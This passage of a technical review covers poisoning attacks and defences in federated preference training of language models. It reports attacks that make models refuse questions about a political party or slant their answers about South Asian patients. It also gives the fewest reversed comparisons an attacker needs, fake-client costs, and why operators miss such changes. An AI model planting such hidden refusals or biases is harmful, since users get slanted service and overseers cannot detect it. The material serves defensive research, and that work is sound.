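The other comparisons between subjects come from pooled training. With refusals making up 12% of the data, Llama 2 refused 93% of questions about the Democratic Party, 91% from lawyers, 90% from gamers and 88% about men. With 100 test questions per subject, gaps of this size may be due to chance. The subject's breadth mattered far more. Refusals on broad subjects reached 68% when 2% of the data was poisoned. When the target was only the Democratic Party's health policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data raised refusals to 73%.

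The refusals also lasted better for some subjects than for others. After further training on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket, the model still refused about a quarter of questions about the Democratic Party or men, and about a fifth of those from gamers or lawyers.

Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned 1% of a model's data and then trained the model on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. The resulting assistant refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but rarely refused the same questions from other patients.

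Refusal may be unusually easy to teach, because the model can already refuse, and once it has written "I'm sorry, but", the rest follows. Teaching it to give a new answer means changing its probabilities over the whole text. The clients here also trained on example answers, not comparisons, so the percentages may not carry over to federated DPO. However, a false comparison that marks the refusal as the better answer would also push the model towards refusing.

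### How many comparisons an attacker needs

Experiments show that particular attacks worked. Theory can give the smallest number of false comparisons that any attacker would need.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who reverses the choices in existing comparisons before DPO training. Choosing A and choosing B give gradients in opposite directions along a line $v$, as explained in the section on leaks. Reversing the choice changes the gradient by exactly $\beta v$, whatever the policy currently predicts, because $\sigma(h)$ and $\sigma(-h)$ add up to one. The proof uses simplified policies that compute probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features, so $v$ is constant too. Each reversal therefore has a fixed effect on the gradient, and the attacker has to find a set of reversals that cancels the effect of the honest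 data.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the honest loss at the policy the attacker wants. Its length measures how hard the honest comparisons would pull the model away from that policy. The attacker then needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

reversals. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a pull of 20, that is 100.

Reversing 100 comparisons is enough to reach the attacker's target only if every reversal has the largest possible effect and they all push in the same direction. If their effects were all at right angles to one another, the same target would take at least 10,000 reversals. For some targets, no set of reversals is enough. In one test with 50 real comparisons and a target known to be reachable, Yang and colleagues' method found the seven reversals that reached it.

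The formula helps explain why Hillel and colleagues found that extra honest feedback gave so little protection. The pull $g$ comes from honest comparisons that conflict with the attacker's target. If the target policy gives strange advice about fasting but ordinary advice about everything else, another 10,000 honest comparisons of recipes would hardly change $g$, while another hundred about fasting could change it a lot.

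Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) show in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* how an attacker can achieve the same effect by reversing fewer comparisons. They study a reward model that computes a weighted sum of features. The labels affect training only through one total per feature, summed across the comparisons, so different sets of reversals can produce the same reward model. Suppose the only feature is length. Reversing ten comparisons in which the preferred answer was 500 words longer has the same effect as reversing fifty in which it was 100 words longer. An attacker can therefore start with any plan and look for the equivalent plan with the fewest reversals. The reduction is greatest when the reward model has few features and the dataset is large, because many plans are then equivalent.

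Other attackers add new comparisons instead of reversing old ones, which is closer to what a malicious client can do. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, prove upper limits on the number needed, and these grow in proportion to the size of the existing dataset. The upper limits show how many comparisons are enough, but fewer might do, so they don't show that the attacker needs that many, as Yang and colleagues conclude. The lower limit that Nika and colleagues prove for DPO falls as the dataset grows, until it no longer rules out any number. They also find that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model, because DPO tends to stay closer to that model.

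All three analyses assume that the attacker knows the honest data. A malicious client in a federation sees only its own comparisons and the shared model, so it would have to guess the honest clients' data and would probably need more false comparisons than the theoretical minimum.

### How many clients attackers control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that research on poisoning assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. Earlier papers on attacks assumed that attackers control up to 25% of clients, and papers on defences assumed up to 50%. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25% of them.

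They put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for false data and 0.01% for manipulated updates, which require breaking into the device. In a system with a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying that many would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would still have to get past the phones' security and avoid detection. They point out that an attacker who could do this might make more money by stealing bank logins.

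At these shares, plain averaging held up much better than the ten-client example suggests. On a handwriting task, false data lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and manipulated updates lowered it to 73.4%. This is probably in part because the server seldom picks an attacker. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, a round of 1,000 phones includes one about a tenth of the time, and the rounds without an attacker can repair some of the damage.

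This is a good argument about general damage to a well-protected phone service. It is less reassuring about preference learning, partly because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks fake accounts. Mozaffari and colleagues estimate an attacker's costs if it doesn't. They assume that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and that one device in 100 has the target app and real data. Getting 100 real clients then means renting 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 100 fake clients cost $100. The prices are illustrative, but fakes plausibly cost far less.

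Fake clients can also do nearly as much harm as compromised ones. In one experiment, 1,000 clients trained a model to recognise ten kinds of object, and the server used an aggregation rule meant to limit the influence of outliers. With 20% of clients malicious, fake clients with no real data lowered accuracy to 32.8%. Using compromised clients instead lowered it to 10.6%, about the same as guessing, but cost the attacker $20,000. The attacker lowered accuracy to 13.3% for $250 by compromising one real client and using its data to generate synthetic data for 249 fake ones.

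An attacker's share of all users can also understate their influence on a particular subject, because few people give feedback on any one subject. Suppose an assistant has a million users and an attacker controls 0.1% of them, or 1,000 accounts. If all of those accounts and 2,000 honest users give feedback about fasting during an illness, the attacker supplies a third of the feedback on that subject. If only 500 honest users do, the attacker supplies two thirds. None of these studies measured how many people give feedback on a typical subject, and that number could matter more than the total number of clients.

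The large shares of poisoned clients assumed in the literature are plausible among hospitals, since one hospital out of ten is 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested for general damage and found that false data caused none when organisations trained together, even under plain averaging. Al Mamun and colleagues sought a narrower effect, and with false data from one client in ten they got the model to refuse most questions on a subject. Shejwalkar and colleagues also think organisations are unlikely to send manipulated updates, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. A contract may deter a hospital, but it does less to stop one employee who can edit the hospital's training data.

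### What an operator would notice

An operator who relied on general tests would probably miss a change confined to one subject. The model that refused 98% of questions about the Democratic Party lost only 0.05 points on helpfulness. In the experiments with poisoned votes, scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at roughly 60%, close to the 63% measured before training.

Usage figures might not help much either. If one question in 200 is about the Democratic Party, refusing 98% of those questions raises the overall refusal rate by about half a percentage point. The cruder attack, which used only false data, would be easier to spot because the model also refused 13% of questions on other subjects.

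Users may complain about refusals, but only if they see them. Al Mamun and colleagues also poisoned a model that summarised CVs and judged whether candidates suited a job. With 1% of the data poisoned, the model rejected 27% of suitable Stanford graduates, but 2% when the researchers changed the university's name. Neither a rejected candidate nor a patient given fluent but slanted advice about a vaccine would have any way of knowing that poisoning was the cause.

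Even general damage can escape notice if it is small. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the operator has no unpoisoned copy of the model to compare with. The operator may therefore conclude that 81% is the best accuracy available.

To catch a change on one subject, the operator has to test that subject and compare the results with those from an earlier version of the model. But the attacker chooses the subject, and the operator of a federated system may not know what its clients ask about. If a test shows that the assistant has started to favour keeping a fast during an illness, the cause could be a thousand fake accounts or a religious community that has just started to give feedback.

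## Defending against poisoning without silencing dissent

*Robust aggregation* rules limit how far a few extreme messages can move the shared model. Researchers designed most of them for clients who agree with one another. Among such clients, an unusual update probably comes from a fault or an attack. In preference learning, an unusual update may also come from someone with unusual values.

### Four ways to limit an extreme update

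Suppose one parameter controls how strongly the assistant advises sick patients to break a religious fast. Seven clients send an update of +1, two who sincerely disagree send −1, and an attacker sends −50. The nine honest updates average 0.56, but the plain average of all ten is −4.5, so one attacker has reversed the direction of the update.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, describe four common rules that would prevent this:

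- **Norm clipping** shrinks any update that is longer than a set limit, then averages.
- **The coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
- **The trimmed mean** drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- **Krum** picks one client's whole update. With $n$ clients and up to $f$ attackers, it adds up the squared distances from each update to the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it, and picks the update with the lowest total.

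In the example, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. An update of +1 has six identical neighbours and one at a distance of 2, so it scores 4. A dissenter's update scores 24 and the attacker's scores 17,807, so Krum picks +1.

| Rule | Result | Attackers it can withstand among ten clients | Does it assume that honest clients have similar data? |
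|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −4.5 | None | No |
| Norm clipping at 1 | 0.4 | Up to four | No |
| Median | 1 | Up to four | Yes |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.5 | One, or up to four if it drops more values | Yes |
| Krum | 1 | Up to three | Yes |

The median and Krum stop the attacker, but they also give the same result the server would get without the two dissenters. Clipping and trimming leave the dissenters some influence.

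Over many rounds, the median can erase a minority's preferences from the model even when nobody attacks. In the earlier population, 70% of people firmly prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, with one person per client. Under plain averaging, the model's predicted chance that a given person prefers A settles at 70%. The median update always comes from the majority, so every round pushes the prediction higher, until the model predicts that everybody prefers A. A trimmed mean that drops 10% of clients at each end does far less harm, with the prediction settling at 75%.

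### The identification problem

An attacker who sends −50 is easy to spot, but one who sends −1 looks exactly like a third dissenter. The server receives seven updates of +1 and three of −1. The honest average is 0.4 if all three of those clients are sincere and 1 if all three are attackers. A rule that uses only the updates must give the same answer in both cases, and even the best compromise, 0.7, is wrong by 0.3 in each. The error would be the same with 700 clients sending +1 and 300 sending −1.

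An attacker can also exploit the defence by copying the majority. If the attacker in the example sends +1, the plain average is 0.6, close to the honest average of 0.56. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages the most central updates, would discard a dissenter's update if set to keep nine of the ten. Its result would be 0.78, which is further from the honest average than the result with no defence.

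Theory confirms that the problem comes from disagreement between honest clients. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) defines a robust rule by how close its result $\hat{x}$ comes to the honest average $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}-\bar{x}\rVert^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients, $\rho^2$ measures how far apart the honest updates are, and $c$ depends on the rule. ("Byzantine" in the title is the usual term for participants who may send anything.) The permitted error is small when honest clients nearly agree and zero when there are no attackers. The median fails the zero-error requirement because it turns the nine honest updates into +1 instead of 0.56. The formula does not include the number of clients, so adding honest clients reduces the permitted error only by lowering $\delta$.

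*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves that some error is unavoidable when honest clients differ. Its proof constructs a robust rule and two training problems with different best models. The rule returns the same result for both problems in every round, so any training method that relies on those results must be wrong on at least one of them.

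No method can serve people whose devices an attacker has taken over, because their own preferences never reach the server, even if those preferences are ordinary. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) takes it as established that no method can minimise the average loss over all clients once some are malicious.

Differences between clients also lower the number of attackers a system can withstand. In one experiment in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), ten honest clients each held images from a single class, and up to nine malicious clients sent reversed updates. Robust rules failed with three attackers, less than a quarter of all clients, although earlier theory suggested they would fail only once half were malicious.

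Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in the larger benchmark, which tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two image-recognition tasks. The table gives accuracy at recognising handwritten digits when the server combined updates after every training step, averaged over attacks that manipulate updates.

| Defence | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% |
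| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

The trimmed mean and Krum did worse than plain averaging when clients held different mixes of digits, even though the clients agreed about what each digit was. Clients with opposing preferences would probably be even harder to defend. FLTrust did well because it uses information beyond the clients' updates.

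### Mixing updates before combining them

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) discusses two methods that reduce the differences between updates before applying a robust rule.

*Bucketing* puts clients into random groups, averages each group's updates and applies the robust rule to the averages. A dissenter's update then counts towards a group average instead of standing alone as an outlier. But one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. If ten clients are paired, three attackers could corrupt three of the five averages, which is a majority. Pairing can therefore lower the share of attackers needed to break the rule from 50% to 25%.

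*Nearest-neighbour mixing* replaces each update with the average of the updates most like it. If each update in the ten-client example becomes the average of itself and its eight closest neighbours, every honest client's update becomes 0.56. The median is then also 0.56, so the attacker has no effect on it and the dissenters keep their full weight.

That is the best possible outcome, but it depends on the attacker being an obvious outlier. If the attacker sends +1 instead, the median after mixing is 0.78, the same error that Multi-Krum makes. Mixing is also known to help only when the share of attackers is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ depends on the robust rule. This limit is always less than one ninth.

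In their vision paper, Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem for preference learning by comparing a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both might send the same update, and according to the paper, no existing method can handle this case.

### Using evidence other than the updates

FLTrust gives the server a small trusted dataset. In each round, the server computes its own update from these data and weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches. An update that points the opposite way gets no weight. The server also rescales every client's update to the same length as its own, so a client can't gain influence by making its update larger.

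If the server's own update in the example is +1, the result is +1 and the dissenters have no influence. If it is −1, the dissenters and the attacker share all the influence and the other seven clients have none. Real updates contain millions of parameters, so a dissenter who agrees with the server about most things would keep some weight. But where values conflict, whoever chooses the trusted data largely decides the outcome, which is much easier to justify for classifying handwritten digits than for giving advice about fasting.

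Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar defence, in which a few trusted clients define a range of acceptable updates and the server filters out updates that fall too far outside it. This would protect dissent only if the trusted clients included some dissenters, such as a hospital that serves the religious minority in question.

Their second suggestion is to check clients' preferences on prompts whose safe answer is already known. A client that prefers an answer telling someone with crushing chest pain to wait until Monday to seek care is either careless or malicious. The check doesn't penalize disagreement about anything else, so it is one of the fairer filters. But a careful attacker would pass it by answering the known prompts correctly and lying only about the vaccine. Jiang and colleagues accept that neither suggestion solves the identification problem, but argue that both make attacks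 harder.

One proposal for future research is to assume that honest clients' preferences lie within a fixed distance of a shared starting point, and to treat anyone further away as an attacker. Somebody would have to choose that point and distance. The rule would label a sincere community outside the limit as malicious and miss any attacker who stayed inside it.

The server can also ask participants for *proof of personhood*, which is evidence (such as an identity document or vouching by existing members) that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. This would stop one attacker from running a thousand fake accounts, and the server would not have to judge anybody's opinions. But an attacker could still pay a thousand real people to lie, and people who want to give feedback about abortion or religion anonymously may refuse to identify themselves.

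Once each account represents one person, the server can limit each person's influence. It can cap the number of comparisons that count towards a client's weight, which would defeat the client that claimed to have 91,000. It can also clip every update to the same maximum length.

If the server clips updates and adds noise for user-level differential privacy, the privacy guarantee also limits poisoning. With an epsilon of 0.1 per person and a $\delta$ of zero, ten people acting together have a combined epsilon of 1, so they cannot make any result more than 2.7 times as likely. A thousand people have a combined epsilon of 100, which is too high to limit them in practice.

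### Tournesol's limits on each contributor

Tournesol is a public website where people compare online videos to help decide which ones should be recommended. *Tournesol* (2021) describes an algorithm that learns each verified contributor's own score for each video from that person's comparisons. The algorithm then learns a global score for the video from the individual scores, giving each contributor a separate weight on each video.

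In the later version described in *Solidago* (2022), contributors influence the scores of only the videos they have compared, so somebody who compares 20 videos dishonestly cannot change the scores of thousands of others. A shared reward model lacks this protection, because every comparison changes parameters it uses to score all answers.

This rule does not carry over directly to a language model, which has to answer questions for which nobody has compared answers. *Solidago* considers using the opinions of similar people to predict what contributors think of videos they have not compared, but warns that this approach has few security guarantees. Tournesol also gathers its comparisons in a central database, so it does not have to screen clients whose data it cannot see.

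*Solidago* also considers giving more voting rights to contributors who represent large, under-represented populations. Malicious contributors could then claim to belong to those populations. Any rule that weights groups equally has the same problem. In the earlier fasting example, an attacker who joined the 10% group would have six times the influence of a member of the 60% group.

### Sincere people who exaggerate

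A real person with real preferences can still misreport them. Suppose one of the two dissenters realises that the server uses a plain average. Sending −50 would move the result towards what they want and make them look exactly like the attacker. If the server used a median instead, exaggerating would gain them nothing.

People can manipulate comparisons more subtly. In the fasting example, answer A won the Borda count with 60% of its comparisons, because 60% of people ranked A above B above C and the other 40% ranked them in reverse. Suppose the 40% now pretend to prefer B to C. B then wins every comparison with C and 40% of those with A, an average of 70%, so it beats A, the answer the 40% like least. Many people would welcome this compromise, but the same tactic can also produce bad results.

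In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how much damage such lies can do. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof.

In their first example, one person cares only about detail and another only about, say, warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both people are truthful, A gives them a total of 1.0 and B a total of 0.75, so A wins. If the first person instead claims to value detail at 0.7 and warmth at −0.7, the apparent totals become 0.5 for A and 0.525 for B, so B wins. The first person's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second person's falls from 0.5 to 0.

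In the worst case, a strategic person can do much more damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under a method that maximises average satisfaction, one strategic person out of $k$ can reduce the average almost to zero even when a nearly ideal policy exists. In their construction, that person disagrees strongly with everybody else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that person, cares about.

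Making a method fully strategyproof has an equally severe drawback. In the worst case, a strategyproof method for $k$ people can achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten people, however much data it has. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed person decide or always choose between the same two options. With ten people, the first kind of rule gives nine of them nothing if they want the opposite of what the decider wants, and the second gives everyone nothing if both options are bad.

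Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves people little to gain from lying:

1. Fit a separate reward function to each person's comparisons, with a margin of error around its weights.
2. For each feature of an answer, take the median of everybody's weights, considering every value within the margins of error.
3. Choose the policy that does best in the worst of those cases.

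Let $d$ be the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per person. The gain from lying is at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, multiplied by a factor that grows if a person's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The policy falls short of the best average by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

with a similar coverage factor in the second term. More people shrink the first term but enlarge the second. To keep the second term constant when going from 10 people to 100, each person would have to make 100 times as many comparisons. That makes the guarantee more useful for a few hospitals with a lot of data than for many phones with little.

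The guarantees also assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the policy can adjust every feature independently. The features of real answers are harder to adjust separately, since a more detailed answer is usually longer too.

The median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it can also remove the minority's influence. In a population where 70% of people have a weight of +1 and 30% have −1, the median stays at +1 and the average at 0.4 however many people take part. The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the average as more people join, so it doesn't shrink here.

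### Safe-FedLLM: recognising harmful training

Recent defences for language models look for particular kinds of harm instead of unusual updates. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that clients training a model to give harmful answers left a recognisable pattern in its LoRA adapter. They trained a simple classifier on updates labelled as ordinary or malicious. During federated training, the classifier estimates how likely each client's update is to be malicious, and the server gives suspicious clients less weight.

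The tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and ten clients, three of them malicious. Three of the ten clients took part in each round. Honest clients had conversations from one of two public collections. The table gives scores from an automatic check for rule-breaking answers to harmful requests, where higher is safer.

| Method | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg without attackers | 90.8 | 84.8 |
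| FedAvg | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 46.0 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow version | 91.9 | 79.4 |

The shadow version has each client train a second adapter used only for detection, so the pattern stays recognisable as the shared model changes. It raised training time by about 3% and nearly doubled the memory Tao and colleagues measured, from 21 to 41 gigabytes. It still scored 94.0 on the first collection when half the clients were malicious.

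The test was unusually hard for the older rules because each round had only three clients. Attackers outnumbered honest clients in about 18% of rounds, and Krum's conditions do not allow for any attackers among three clients. A test with more clients per round would be fairer.

Safe-FedLLM also had advantages that a real operator may lack. Its classifier learned from the same kinds of harmful data that the attackers used. The classifier works only for the model it was built for, and clients have to start from the same random numbers as its training runs. Clients train the shadow adapter themselves, so an attacker who controls the software could train it on harmless data and send a result that looks harmless.

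The tests included no sincere dissenters. An operator can reasonably forbid help with crimes, whatever the clients prefer, and train a classifier to enforce that rule. But labeling updates about religious fasting as malicious or honest would require taking a side on fasting.

### FedDetox: filtering on the device

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with well-meaning clients who have harmful training data, such as private chats that contain abuse. Each device runs a 25-million-parameter classifier trained to imitate a much larger safety model. When the classifier flags a prompt, the device replaces the comparison with one that ranks a refusal above the original answer. The device then trains with federated DPO as usual.

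The tests used ten clients, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 16,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. Direct harmful requests succeeded 10.8% of the time before training, 30.8% after training on the unfiltered data, and 14.0% after training with FedDetox. Discarding the flagged comparisons without adding refusals lowered the rate only to 25.6%, so most of the benefit came from the refusals. The model trained with FedDetox still answered 94.4% of safe prompts that sound dangerous. But the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 46.9% to 33.9% with the unfiltered data, and FedDetox raised it only to 38.9%.

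FedDetox cannot stop an attacker, who would switch off the filter. It also overrides honest clients' preferences when the filter is wrong. For example, doctors who compare answers about overdoses may have good reasons for preferring a detailed one, but the filter could replace their preference with one for refusing to answer.

### DPO that expects reversed choices

A third defence works on the comparisons themselves. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build on their earlier finding that, at least for simplified policies, reversing a choice changes the DPO gradient by a fixed amount that depends on the two answers but not on which was chosen. A defender can therefore calculate how much damage each reversal could do without knowing which choices an attacker has reversed.

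Yang and colleagues' first method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons whose reversal could do the most damage. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. In the main test, attackers reversed 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons, and the researchers measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data. When the attackers chose the most damaging comparisons to reverse, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K.

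That attack is the ideal case for Trim-K, because the defence removes exactly the comparisons the attacker reversed. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, the gain was small. Trim-K with an added penalty for moving away from the starting policy reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. The defender must also know roughly how many choices the attacker has reversed. Setting $K$ too low voids the guarantee, and setting it too high discards good data. When the attacker has reversed only a few choices, the defence can do more harm than the attack.

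Trim-K treats majority and minority opinions alike because it ignores which answer won. But it removes comparisons between very different answers first. These may include a choice between breaking a fast and keeping it, so the method could discard some of the comparisons that reveal most about people's values.

Yang and colleagues worked with pooled data. In a federation, the server has no comparisons to trim, and a malicious client would not trim its own. Their method could still help a hospital protect its data from an employee who reverses other doctors' choices.

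### Screening updates that the server cannot see

Most of these defences require the server to inspect each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. In the ten-client example, the server would receive only the total, −45. It could not compute a median, run Krum or tell that one client had sent −50. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that even a simple limit on size becomes harder to apply to encrypted updates.

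Cryptography can restore that limit. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a client prove a statement to the server without revealing anything else. In *RoFL* (2021), each client sends a commitment for every number in its update, which fixes the number while keeping it hidden, and a proof that the update is no larger than the limit. The server rejects any client whose proof fails. In the example, the attacker can no longer send −50 and does best by sending −1, which gives an average of 0.4, the same as with norm clipping.

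These proofs take a lot of computation because an adapter may contain 4.2 million numbers. The server can reduce the work by having clients prove that a random sample of the numbers is within the limit. *RoFL* assumes that a successful attack needs at least 0.5% of the numbers to exceed the limit. On that assumption, checking about 3,700 numbers would have a one in 100 million chance of missing the attack. An attacker who can succeed with fewer numbers over the limit might escape detection.

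Later systems develop the same idea. *Armadillo* (2025) limits both the largest number in an update and the update's overall length, and also allows for clients dropping out. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients scale their updates to a standard length and can prove they have done so.

A limit on the size of updates treats dissenters fairly because it applies equally to updates in any direction. For the same reason, it does not detect false comparisons. The clients that taught a model to refuse questions about one political party could do so by training normally on false data, and their updates might well have passed a size check.

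In *SLVR* (2025), several parties check clients' updates by computing jointly on encrypted data, so none of them sees an individual update. They limit each update's size to a multiple of the median size, and also test whether it makes the model more or less accurate on other clients' data. An update that lowers accuracy is suspicious in image recognition, but in preference learning a dissenter's update should lower accuracy on the majority's comparisons, so this test could penalise people for disagreeing.

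Another approach uses secure aggregation within groups. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) divides clients into fixed groups by a hash of their ID numbers. Each group trains its own policy, and the policies vote on what to do. If a group uses plain averaging, the server needs only the group's total. One malicious client can corrupt only one group, so if nine groups vote eight to one for an action, three malicious clients cannot change the result.

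Fang and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, where it performed almost as well as a system that wasn't under attack. Applying it to preferences raises the same two difficulties as before. A total over a small group of clients reveals more about each member. And because the grouping is effectively random, each group would contain roughly the same majority, which would win nearly every vote.

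## Testing whether people with different values are better served

A defence against poisoning or a careless aggregation rule can raise a model's average score while removing a minority's preferences. An average score therefore cannot show whether people with different values are better served. The right test depends on what counts as serving them well.

### Three meanings of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a language model can be pluralistic:

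- *Overton pluralism* means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a particular point of view on request.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

When a patient asks about fasting during an illness, an Overton-pluralistic assistant explains both how to stop the fast and how to keep it safely. A steerable assistant gives advice that fits the patient's religion. A distributional assistant might recommend stopping 60% of the time and keeping the fast 40%. That would help a researcher predict survey results, but the advice a patient got would depend on chance.

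Serving people with different values can mean three things, and each needs its own test. To test whether a model covers the range of reasonable answers, Sorensen and colleagues suggest collecting people's answers, polling others on which are reasonable, and checking how many of those the model covers. Somebody has to decide how much support makes an answer reasonable, and setting that level too low creates false balance. To test whether a model can answer from a requested view, people or specially trained reward models can judge whether its answers reflect that view, though broad labels risk stereotyping people. To test whether a model's answers match a population's opinions, researchers can compare them with a survey, once they have decided whose opinions the model should match.

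A federated reward model could help most with steerable pluralism, the category in which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalised reward models. Unlike a single reward model averaged over everybody, one that has learned a particular group's preferences can train an assistant to answer as that group would like and score how well it does so.

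Comparisons encourage Overton pluralism only if people like answers that set out several views. In the fasting example, nobody preferred the answer that did this. Clients could also vote on which answers are reasonable. Once somebody has defined the range of reasonable answers, training a model to cover it looks feasible, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives.

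Federated experiments have come closest to testing distributional pluralism. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) had a policy estimate what share of people would choose each survey option. But a model can estimate that 60% of people would stop fasting and still recommend stopping every time. The prompt also refers to "a typical group" without naming a country, so the policy gives the same numbers for every country and can score well in all of them only to the extent that the countries agree.

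### The comparisons a fair test needs

To find out whether a federated method serves people better, researchers need to compare it with at least three alternatives.

| Alternative | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Each client trains alone on its own data | Whether taking part helps the client |
| Pooled training without user identities | Whether the whole federated system does better than one model for everyone |
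| Pooled training with identities and personalisation | What keeping the data apart costs |

Most claims about federated personalisation rest on the second comparison, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. A model that has no information about who is choosing must make the same prediction for everyone, so its accuracy is at most the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. That limit is 50% for an even split and 70% for a 70–30 split, where the model is right about everyone in the majority and no one in the minority. More data or a bigger model cannot raise the limit, but knowing whose choice is being predicted can, whether or not the training is federated.

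For example, suppose pooled training scores 50% without identities and 93% with them, and a personalised federated method scores 90%. The federated method's 40-point gain over pooled training without identities combines a 43-point gain from telling people apart with a 3-point loss from keeping their data separate.

A server that held everybody's comparisons, labelled by person, could run the federated method by simulating each client. The best pooled method therefore cannot do worse than the federated one on the same data. If a federated method beats pooled training on data labelled by person, the researchers probably chose or tuned the pooled method badly.

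The test should also include the starting model, partly because Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard alignment can make models less representative. In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues compared their adaptive rule with training on the single most popular answer to each question. On ranking survey options, training on the most popular answers lowered Gemma's average score from 0.461 to 0.339. The adaptive rule reached 0.511, which is 0.17 above the comparison model but only 0.05 above the starting model.

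Researchers should report every group's result. Sorensen and colleagues recommend measuring each objective separately, and call one model a *Pareto improvement* on another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If each group's satisfaction is an objective, this strictly defines "better served" without weighting the groups. When some groups gain and others lose, neither model is a Pareto improvement, but readers can see which groups gained and which lost.

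### What published studies compare

| Study | Training alone | Pooled, no identities | Pooled, with identities | Results for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBis and FedBiscuit, Wu and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| PluralLLM, Srewa and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| APPA, Srewa and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| FedGD on simulated clients, Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, one model per true group | Yes |
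| FedGD on real annotators, Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only by tuning the pooled model for each annotator | No, only the spread |

PluralLLM comes closest to a fair comparison using real survey data. Its pooled version is also given some of each group's answers before it makes a prediction, so it can distinguish the groups. This lends some support to its finding that keeping the groups' data separate did no visible harm.

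Koo and colleagues mainly compare FedVPA-GP with other federated methods, including two that train one model for everyone. The pooled-data method they adapted it from, which already represents each user separately, would also be a natural comparison. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* likewise compares its private adapters with ordinary federated DPO, so it cannot show how much performance is lost by not pooling the data.

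### Clients who are not really people

Good comparisons still need suitable data, and many of the clients in these studies are not individual people. Within each study, FedBiscuit's 200 clients built from Reddit upvotes and FedVPA-GP's helpfulness and harmlessness clients differ from one another because of how the researchers divided a dataset.

Each client in the Reddit summary data is a real annotator with an ID. But the annotators worked to agreed standards, and summaries of Reddit posts seldom touch on religion or politics. A method could therefore serve all these annotators well and still fail patients who disagree about fasting.

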